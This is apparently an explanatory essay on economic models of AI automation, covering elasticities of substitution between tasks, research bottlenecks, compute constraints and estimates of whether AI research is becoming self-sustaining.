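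If machines do everything, capital produces all output, and output can be reinvested in more capital. Aghion and colleagues show that growth then depends on how productive capital is:

$$g_Y = g_B + sB - \delta$$

Here $B$ is output per unit of capital, $g_B$ is its growth rate, $s$ is the share of output invested, and δ is depreciation. Jones and Tonetti use 20 percent for $s$, 5 percent for δ and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. With these values, if machines improve by 4 percent a year, output grows by 7 percent a year at first. Growth reaches 15 percent after 17 years, when $B$ has doubled, and 31 percent after 35 years. Even full automation therefore need not bring explosive growth at once, unless machines improve faster or AI also speeds up research.

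If the share of tasks done by humans approaches zero but never reaches it, growth is faster when automation is faster. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of this case in which growth is explosive and others in which it stays finite.

How much the choice among these cases matters for a forecast also depends on the pace of automation. Going from 81 to 95 percent automation takes 79 years at the historical rate but 13 years at a 10 percent rate. Someone who expects slow automation can leave the question open, as Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation does for its first 75 years, but for someone who expects fast automation, the choice determines whether the boom lasts.

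### Better machines against wider automation

Economists have looked to capital's share of income for signs of where the economy is heading. Aghion and colleagues write the race between more plentiful machines, which lower that share when tasks are complements, and wider automation, which raises it, as

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

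where $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the income shares of capital and labour. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half of the tasks, and there are two units of capital for every worker. Capital then earns a third of all income. If the capital stock doubles, its share falls to 20 percent. To bring the share back to a third, machines would have to take over about 9 percent more of all tasks, raising the automated share from 50 to 59 percent.

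Growth can speed up without any change in capital's share of income, so watching that share alone would give no warning. Aghion and colleagues find that if automation proceeds at the pace that keeps the share constant, output growth equals overall productivity growth plus $f$ times the growth rate of capital, where $f$ is the fraction of tasks machines do. If overall productivity grows by 1 percent a year and capital grows as fast as output, growth is 2 percent when machines do half of the tasks and 10 percent when they do nine tenths. In practice capital would lag behind as growth sped up, so the acceleration would be slower.

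Growth has been steady, but in Aghion and colleagues' model, a constant automation rate gives balanced growth only if nothing else improves. Benjamin Jones, who helped develop that model, later relaxed this condition with Xiaojie Liu. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Liu's 2024 paper lets machines improve at different speeds in different tasks, and shows that growth can be balanced long before automation is complete if wider automation raises capital's share of income as fast as better machines lower it. In the paper's full model, innovation drives both the spread of automation and the improvement of machines.

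In US manufacturing, Jones and Liu find that machines' average productivity at their tasks has hardly grown since 1960, whereas Jones and Tonetti find machines improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Part of the difference may arise because machines are worse at newly automated tasks, which pulls the average down. Jones and Liu also assume that people's productivity at each task never changes. If they are right about machines, past growth depended even more directly on automating new tasks.

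### When machines reach the last human task

Growiec studies what happens when a job consists of two complementary steps and machines can do one step or both. His example is photography. Kodak automated gradually and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Fifteen people founded Instagram in 2010, and Facebook bought it two years later for more than a billion dollars. The comparison exaggerates the change, since Instagram relied on phones and networks that other companies' employees built, but it shows the difference between automating part of a service and automating all of it.

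The next table shows a simple version of his model with σ = 0.5. A machine is as good as a person at one of two steps. At the other, it is either useless (partial automation) or a tenth as good (full automation).

| Machines per worker | Output, partial automation | Labour's income share | Output, full automation | Labour's income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3.2 | 1.5 | 76% | 1.5 | 76% |
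| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 2.3 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 12.7 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 117 | 1% |

The two economies are identical up to 3.2 machines per worker. People specialise in the step they are better at, and labour's share rises. At 3.2 machines per worker, the wage reaches ten times the rental price of a machine, so a machine that is a tenth as good as a person becomes worth using. With full automation, output then grows with the number of machines, and the wage stops rising at about 2.3 times its original level. With partial automation, the wage keeps rising to four times its original level, but output never passes 2.

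We therefore cannot tell from past data which of the two economies we live in. Growiec makes a similar point about estimates, including his own with Jakub Mućk, in which the US capital-labour elasticity has fallen since the 1980s. A fall is consistent with both partial automation and the early stage of full automation. The same is true of a low σ estimated today, which describes how people and machines work together while there is still a step that only people do.

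### A long tail of human tasks

*Data-Driven Automation* explains how the human share could shrink without machines hitting a hard limit. In its model, doing a task produces data, and data make machines better at that task, with diminishing returns. When tasks are complements, the economy needs every task, so people keep doing the ones that machines are bad at. Their work generates the data that machines lack, which eventually allows machines to replace them. In this model, a low σ therefore pushes the economy towards full automation, even though it limits output for any given set of automated tasks.

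The last tasks are automated slowly, though. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share of tasks eventually declines as a power law. If doubling the data makes machines about 15 percent more productive, as in the paper's simulations, the human share halves each time the total elapsed time increases 16-fold. If people still do 10 percent of the tasks after 20 years, they would do 5 percent after 320 years. People keep these tasks because the machines, though able to do them, are worth more in other tasks.

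If the economy can build more machines, however, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements. The long tail therefore describes an economy well only if it is short of chips or power and cannot keep adding them. The model also assumes that machines improve without limit at every task as data accumulate, so its prediction of full automation is not evidence against some tasks staying human for reasons unrelated to skill.

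### Why some tasks might stay human

Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. The reasons differ from task to task, and some are likely to last longer than others.

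Rewiring a building is hard for machines because it is physical work in an unfamiliar place. Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as continuing, but slower than progress in cognitive tasks. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical work to change in stages, first with people working under AI direction and later with robots that build more robots. Much of a skilled trade is cognitive. A plumber must recognise the problem, choose a plan and decide what to do from second to second, and Davidson counts all of this as work that AI could do. AI might then guide an untrained person through a repair, so that only the handwork stays human and many more people could do it. Physical work looks like a serious bottleneck for years or decades, but it seems unlikely to be a permanent one.

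Laws can keep a task human no matter how capable AI becomes, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription. Such a rule may protect only a small part of the job, since AI could do all the work before the approval. The rule also becomes more expensive as the rest of the economy grows. When nearly all other work is cheap, the protected tasks account for most of the cost of what people buy, which gives voters and companies more reason to change the rule. Some laws would remain, but they seem unlikely to protect 5 percent of all tasks in every country.

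Customers' preference for people could keep some tasks human the longest. Fans watch professional football to see people play, and some parents will want a human teacher at any price. In a CES function with σ below one, a shortage of footballers limits total output just as a shortage of electricity does, but in reality it would not stop anyone from building factories. If people spent most of their income on human services, measured growth would slow through the Baumol effect, while the production of machines, medicines and weapons could still grow very fast. For forecasts of material output, human tasks therefore matter most when other production depends on them.

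New tasks could also replenish the share of tasks that people do. *Data-Driven Automation* suggests that people would have an initial advantage at new tasks, because they learn from far fewer examples than AI does. The advantage would be short-lived if AI could use data from similar older tasks. Growiec criticises models in which people always do new tasks first, because such models rule out full automation by assumption.

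### The industrialisation objection

By a rough guess that Davidson accepts, industrialisation automated 70 percent or more of the tasks that made up pre-industrial output, yet it did not cause explosive growth. If so, why would automating most of today's tasks cause it?

Davidson does not think the objection undermines his model, and the growth formula shows why it need not. At σ = 0.3, automating 70 percent of tasks multiplies output by 5.6 if workers can move. That adds 1.1 percentage points to annual growth if the automation takes 150 years, and 17 if it takes 10. A task model with slow automation would predict the history of industrialisation, so that history counts against forecasts that derive explosive growth from a high automated share without also assuming a fast pace.

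Growth also sped up. According to figures in Davidson's report, world output took 223 years to double around 1820, 83 years around 1870, 33 years around 1913 and 15 years around 1977. Population growth explains part of this, and the acceleration has since stopped: the doubling time was 19 years in 2019. Still, the period hardly supports the view that automation leaves growth unchanged.

Growiec also points out that industrial machines mostly replaced muscles and still needed people to control them, so they increased the demand for human thinking. AI replaces the thinking as well. That makes full automation more likely than it was in the age of steam, but it does not mean the change will be fast.

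The objection is strongest as a warning about pace. A forecast of 10 percent needs a specific reason why AI will take over tasks about six times as fast as earlier machines did. One possible reason is that AI, unlike steam engines, can take over research tasks, including research on AI itself.

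## Bottlenecks in research and between researchers and compute

Machines take over a new task only after someone has worked out how to build them, so the speed of research helps determine the automation rate. Research bottlenecks therefore delay all later machines, while production bottlenecks limit the value of existing ones. If the automation rate rises in proportion to the speed of research, AI that makes research three times as fast would raise the rate from its historical 1.7 percent a year to 5.1 percent. At σ = 0.3, automation would then add 7.3 percentage points to annual growth instead of 2.4. If bottlenecks held the speed-up to 1.4 times, automation would add only 3.4 points.

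The elasticity of substitution may differ between research and production. Davidson, for instance, assumed that extra cognitive work achieves far more in research than in supplying goods. AI research also has its own bottleneck, the computing power ("compute") that researchers need to test their ideas.

### Benjamin Jones's model of a research field

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much faster a given research budget produces results when AI improves. He treats research as a CES function of tasks:

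$$\dot Z = \zeta Z^{\phi}\left(\int_0^1 r_j^{\rho}\,dj\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$Z$ is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells, and $\dot Z$ is the improvement per year. $r_j$ is the amount of research task $j$, such as reading the literature or running a trial. The exponent φ (phi) is negative if each advance makes the next one harder and positive if it makes the next one easier, and ζ sets the scale. He assumes ρ is negative, so research tasks are complements.

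People can do every research task, while machines can do only some. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget picks whichever is cheaper for each task and moves money freely between tasks. Written with σ, his result for the change in the speed of research is

$$\text{speed-up}=\left[m^{-(1-\sigma)}\,\frac{1-h(1-f)}{f}\,s+h(1-s)\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

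Here $f$ is the share of research tasks that machines do at the start, and $s$ is the machines' share of research spending. AI can then make machines $m$ times as productive and leave people with only a fraction $h$ of the research tasks they used to do.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, which is roughly the non-labour share of US research spending. AI then takes over half of the human tasks, and machines become ten times as productive. The first term in the brackets is 0.316 × 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.158, and the second is 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. Their sum is 0.491, and raising it to the power −2 gives 4.1, so research becomes about four times as fast.

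| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than before | 10 times as productive | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 133 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 2,250 | no limit |

Large speed-ups require machines to take over more tasks and to do them much more cheaply than people. Even extremely capable machines achieve little if they only do the tasks that machines already do.

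Benjamin Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative because the industrial revolution raised growth by about 10 to 20 times. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI must take over roughly half of the human research tasks before such a speed-up is possible. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive to reach it. If AI takes over 80 percent, they must become about 10 times as productive.

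He applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of a field's human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, these geniuses would not make the field ten times as fast. The limit differs by field because nearly all tasks in pure mathematics and software design are cognitive, while drug development and particle physics need experiments.

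The table also assumes that every research machine improves, which is too generous, since AI does not make a particle accelerator or a laboratory building more productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones, unlimited productivity at those tasks speeds research up by just 44 percent. That would still make a large difference over 150 years, since raising annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent would multiply living standards about 47-fold instead of 15-fold.

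### How strong are the bottlenecks between research tasks?

The speed-up is sensitive to σ. If AI takes over 90 percent of human research tasks and becomes unlimited in all machine tasks, the speed-up is 48-fold at σ = 0.3, 225-fold at 0.5 and 3,375-fold at two thirds.

Benjamin Jones bases his value of 0.5 mainly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the function separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, found complements in all of them, and got a ρ of about −1 for the median field. However, they compared teams of different people, so their estimate shows how far a strong researcher makes up for a weaker colleague. Machine work may make up for missing human work to a different degree.

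He also cites Amdahl's law from computer science, under which a program's speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. A harmonic mean corresponds to ρ = −1, but Amdahl's law already includes the time that a faster step frees for the others, so it matches the budget formula at σ = 0. If a third of a program's running time goes to steps that become infinitely fast, the program runs 1.5 times as fast, compared with 2.25 times in the table. Where research is a fixed sequence of steps, the bottlenecks are stronger than he assumes.

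His last piece of evidence is the computer. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence against a high σ. It cannot narrow the range much further, because a task that takes up 5 percent of a budget adds little even when it becomes free. The gain would be 8 percent at σ = 0.3 and 19 percent at σ = 0.7.

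These speed-ups are the immediate effects of better AI, and if ideas get harder to find, part of the gain fades as a field advances. The Baumol effect adds a second bottleneck when the economy combines the results of different fields, so a 225-fold speed-up in software research alone would not raise economic growth anywhere near 225-fold.

### Feedback across research sectors

Better AI software can speed up the research that improves it further, as in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. To see when this loop gets stronger, suppose that 1 percent more research input eventually makes software 1.2 percent better.

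When people do all the research, better software does not add to research input. If AI accounts for half of research costs, a 1 percent improvement in software adds about 0.5 percent to research input, which eventually improves software by another 0.6 percent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. If AI does all the research, each round adds 1.2 percent for every 1 percent in the round before. Automation then offsets the diminishing returns, and progress keeps accelerating.

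Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of sectors, where research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Growth keeps rising if all the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. With just two sectors, software ($S$) and chips ($H$), neither of which could accelerate alone, and with constant elasticities, the condition is

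$$a_{SS}+\frac{a_{SH}\,a_{HS}}{1-a_{HH}}>1$$

where $a_{SH}$ is the percentage by which software eventually improves when chips improve by 1 percent, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

In the example where AI accounts for half of research costs, $a_{SS}$ = 0.6. If a 1 percent improvement in software improves chips by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by 0.6 percent, the route through chips adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is too weak for growth to keep rising. But a richer economy also spends more on research. If that adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and growth keeps rising, although no single loop would have been enough. Jones and Tonetti's Φ, which measures how strongly output, research and automation reinforce one another, is similar but includes only one kind of research.

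Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth rises without limit. Although 5 percent is a small share, fully automating software research is a very demanding assumption, and it leaves no human task in that field to slow progress. The simulation is therefore more informative about what follows full automation of software research than about how long that automation will take.

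Trammell and Korinek are more cautious, concluding that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not produce one by itself. The network condition allows for this, because the feedback loops through software alone can be too weak to meet it.

### Partial automation of AI research

If AI can do only a fixed set of research tasks and σ is below one, AI's share of research costs falls as its work becomes plentiful, and the feedback loops weaken. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

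How fast is enough? *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) provides a way to answer this. In its model, better AI technology has two effects. A 1 percent improvement raises the research work that AI does per unit of compute by η (eta) percent, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. (This μ has nothing to do with the μ in Jones and Tonetti's model.)

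Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed and AI already does most research tasks. The CES function then implies that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises total research input by

$$\min\left(\eta,\ \frac{\mu}{1-\sigma}\right)\ \text{percent}$$

in the long run. With η = 1, μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, that is 0.6 percent, so the remaining human tasks waste part of the gain in efficiency. At σ = 0.3 it falls to 0.43 percent. For human tasks not to hold back research at all, μ must be at least half of η when σ is 0.5, and at least 70 percent of η when σ is 0.3.

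An AI company could therefore make its systems a thousand times cheaper to run and still see little acceleration if those systems cannot learn the research tasks that people still do. The same σ would barely slow progress if each new generation of systems took over a good part of those tasks. The same is true in production, where the pace of automation matters more than the exact value of σ.

### Unlimited researchers with fixed compute

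*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only how AI thinking replaces human thinking, and leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. Many AI researchers consider compute the more serious bottleneck. Researchers have to test an idea for training a model in a training run, and thinking faster does not reduce the compute that run needs.

Treat AI research as a CES function of compute, $C$, and researchers, $L$, human or artificial, with both measured relative to today:

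$$F=\left[\gamma\,C^{\rho_C}+(1-\gamma)\,L^{\rho_C}\right]^{1/\rho_C}$$

The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of compute, and $\rho_C$ corresponds to $\sigma_C$, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If both inputs are equally important (γ = 0.5) and $\rho_C$ is −0.4, then $\sigma_C$ is about 0.71. Unlimited AI researchers with today's compute would then raise research input by a factor of at most $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 5.7. The table shows the speed-up at this and other elasticities.

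| $\sigma_C$ | Researchers × 2 | Researchers × 10 | Researchers × 100 | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The ceiling of 5.7 also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of 0.3, the ceiling is 20, and at 0.7 it is 2.4. Equal weights are a reasonable guess because AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems so scarce that the other is useless.

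A speed-up of 5.7 would fit ten years of progress in AI software into 21 months. But the speed-up would not keep growing, whereas in a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep improving their own software at an ever faster rate on a fixed stock of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for such an explosion. They assume that an AI system can fully replace a human AI researcher, so better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. The quality of algorithms, $A$, then improves according to

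$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$$

Here θ sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If φ is below one, each further percentage improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. The right-hand column of the next table shows what the conditions imply when φ is 0.4, λ is 0.7 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity $\sigma_C$ | Condition for an explosion | Example |
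|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.75, no explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, explosion |

If $\sigma_C$ is below one, an explosion requires φ to be above one. With φ above one, even a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They therefore think an explosion is plausible only if researchers and compute are substitutes.

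The sharp line at $\sigma_C$ = 1 is slightly misleading because it describes what happens in the limit. At $\rho_C$ = −0.2, or $\sigma_C$ = 0.83, the two inputs are complements and the model has no explosion, but with equal weights the ceiling on progress is 32 times the current speed. At that speed, a decade of progress would take less than four months. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal before the ceiling became relevant.

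### The argument from past compute

Compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown far less. This is hard to reconcile with a low $\sigma_C$.

Only three or four years before 2025, the leading companies had 100 times less compute. With that much compute, today's number of researchers, equal weights and $\rho_C$ = −0.4, the function implies that unlimited extra researchers could have sped up progress by only 44 percent. Most people in the field would say extra researchers were worth much more than that. For 2012, with a hundred-millionth of today's compute and a thousandth of today's researchers, the implied gain from unlimited researchers is 2.5 percent, although good ideas mattered far more than that at the time.

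Spending also suggests that $\sigma_C$ is above one. If it were below one, compute's share of research costs should fall as compute gets cheaper, just as drafting's share of costs did in the law firm. But AI companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as its price fell sharply.

These arguments count against a CES function of researchers and raw compute, and they make a value of $\rho_C$ well below −0.2 hard to defend. They are much weaker objections if the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. What researchers learn from a small model does not always hold for a large one, so they need experiments near the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment requires more compute. A company with 100 times as much compute, whose largest models also take 100 times as much to train, can run no more of these experiments than before. If these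 experiments are the scarce input, that input has hardly grown since 2012, and companies have to spend more on compute just to run the same number.

Another argument against the ceiling starts from a hypothetical AI company with today's compute but researchers who think ten times more slowly. If it would advance at only a tenth of today's speed, it seems odd that researchers who think ten times faster should raise the speed by much less than ten times. At $\rho_C$ = −0.4, the slow company advances at about a quarter of today's speed and the fast one at 2.4 times today's speed. With this function, returns therefore start to fade right at the present number and speed of researchers, which looks like a coincidence.

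The balance between researchers and compute is less of a coincidence than it looks, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and they would buy less of an input that was nearly useless at the margin. Still, the symmetry of the CES function is suspicious. It implies that unlimited compute with today's researchers would also speed up progress by at most 5.7 times, although with enough compute a company could search through designs automatically. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence through a huge number of trials without any researchers.

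The number of useful experiments can also change. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, the same compute gives them a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor constant, but better AI researchers might raise it, and whether they can is probably the most important open question about this bottleneck. The ceiling is proportional to the number of experiments, so if AI researchers could learn from runs a tenth as large, it would rise from 5.7 to 57.

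Neither version accounts for time, which also limits research. Some experiments have to be run in sequence, and a training run takes days. If researchers need the results of one run to plan the next, adding compute or researchers helps less than the formulas imply.

### Estimates from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also estimated $\sigma_C$ directly from 27 company-year observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the same equation as studies of the capital-labour elasticity, but replaced capital and its rental price with compute and its rental price. Their estimate of $\sigma_C$ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute easy substitutes. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments the size of a frontier model, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable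 from zero, so researchers and experiments would be almost perfect complements.

The same company can produce both results. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rises 380-fold. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is then 2.58. If the largest models also come to need 1,000 times as much compute, an experiment at the largest scale becomes 100 times as expensive relative to wages, and the company runs only 0.38 times as many per employee. The elasticity between experiments and labor is then about 0.2.

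Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The data for the first are better. But if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it drastically, which counts against the figure of 2.58. The discovery during these years that larger models work better also counts against it, because it gave companies a reason to buy compute whatever the price. The equation attributes all of that buying to falling prices, so it probably overstates $\sigma_C$.

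The second estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. They also had to guess many of the wages, and their staff numbers include people who do no research.

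Neither figure matches the 0.71 behind the ceiling of 5.7, but 0.71 falls just inside the usual 95 percent range for the second. Whitfill and Wu's simulations give that estimate a standard error of 0.42, which puts the upper end of the range at about 0.72. The data are thus compatible with almost no gain from unlimited AI researchers, with a ceiling near 5.7, and, if raw compute is the right input, with no ceiling at all. Their paper mainly shows that the answer depends on what kind of experiments research requires, which cannot be determined from company accounts alone.

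### The speed-up measured by 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work for economists to measure its effect on AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the existing evidence to test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or in training compute. In their baseline model, the condition is

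$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,Q}\,\varepsilon_{Q,A}>1$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $Q$ is the capability of AI systems (which they call $C$), and each ε (epsilon) is an elasticity. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The product is the loop through AI: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

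Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each point gained on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on what companies report about how much AI helps their engineers. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise research productivity 2.4-fold, while self-sustaining progress would need a fourfold rise.

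On this estimate the loop was still too weak in September 2026, though by a factor that is small compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They see ample evidence that the return has been increasing, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

If research tasks are complements (σ < 1) and AI keeps doing the same ones, each improvement in AI should help less than the last. The observed increase in the return means either that AI has been taking over new research tasks fast enough to outweigh this effect, or that the tasks are easier to substitute for one another than Benjamin Jones assumes. The first explanation seems more likely, given how many kinds of work coding agents have learned to do.

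The 9 percent figure is much weaker evidence about $\sigma_C$, because it measures the productivity of engineers, whose work is only one of the inputs to research. If AI doubles what researchers can do, research speeds up by 33 percent at $\sigma_C$ = 0.5 and by 47 percent at 2.58, and no current measurement is precise enough to tell these apart. Only an elasticity near zero would be detectable, because research would then hardly speed up. The difference between the two elasticities becomes large once AI multiplies research labour tenfold or more. If experiments are a bottleneck, AI speeds up progress less than it speeds up engineers, and the loop is weaker than the 9 percent suggests.

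Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short, including data and compute, which is needed both for training and for running AI researchers. Past progress in algorithms depended on steadily growing compute, and a lack of power or capital may slow that growth. But more output can pay for more chips and data, so these limits are less rigid over a decade than over a year or two.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could become very good at improving its own code while learning little about nursing or construction. A software explosion of this kind would raise the automation rate in the rest of the economy much less than one would expect from the speed of AI research.
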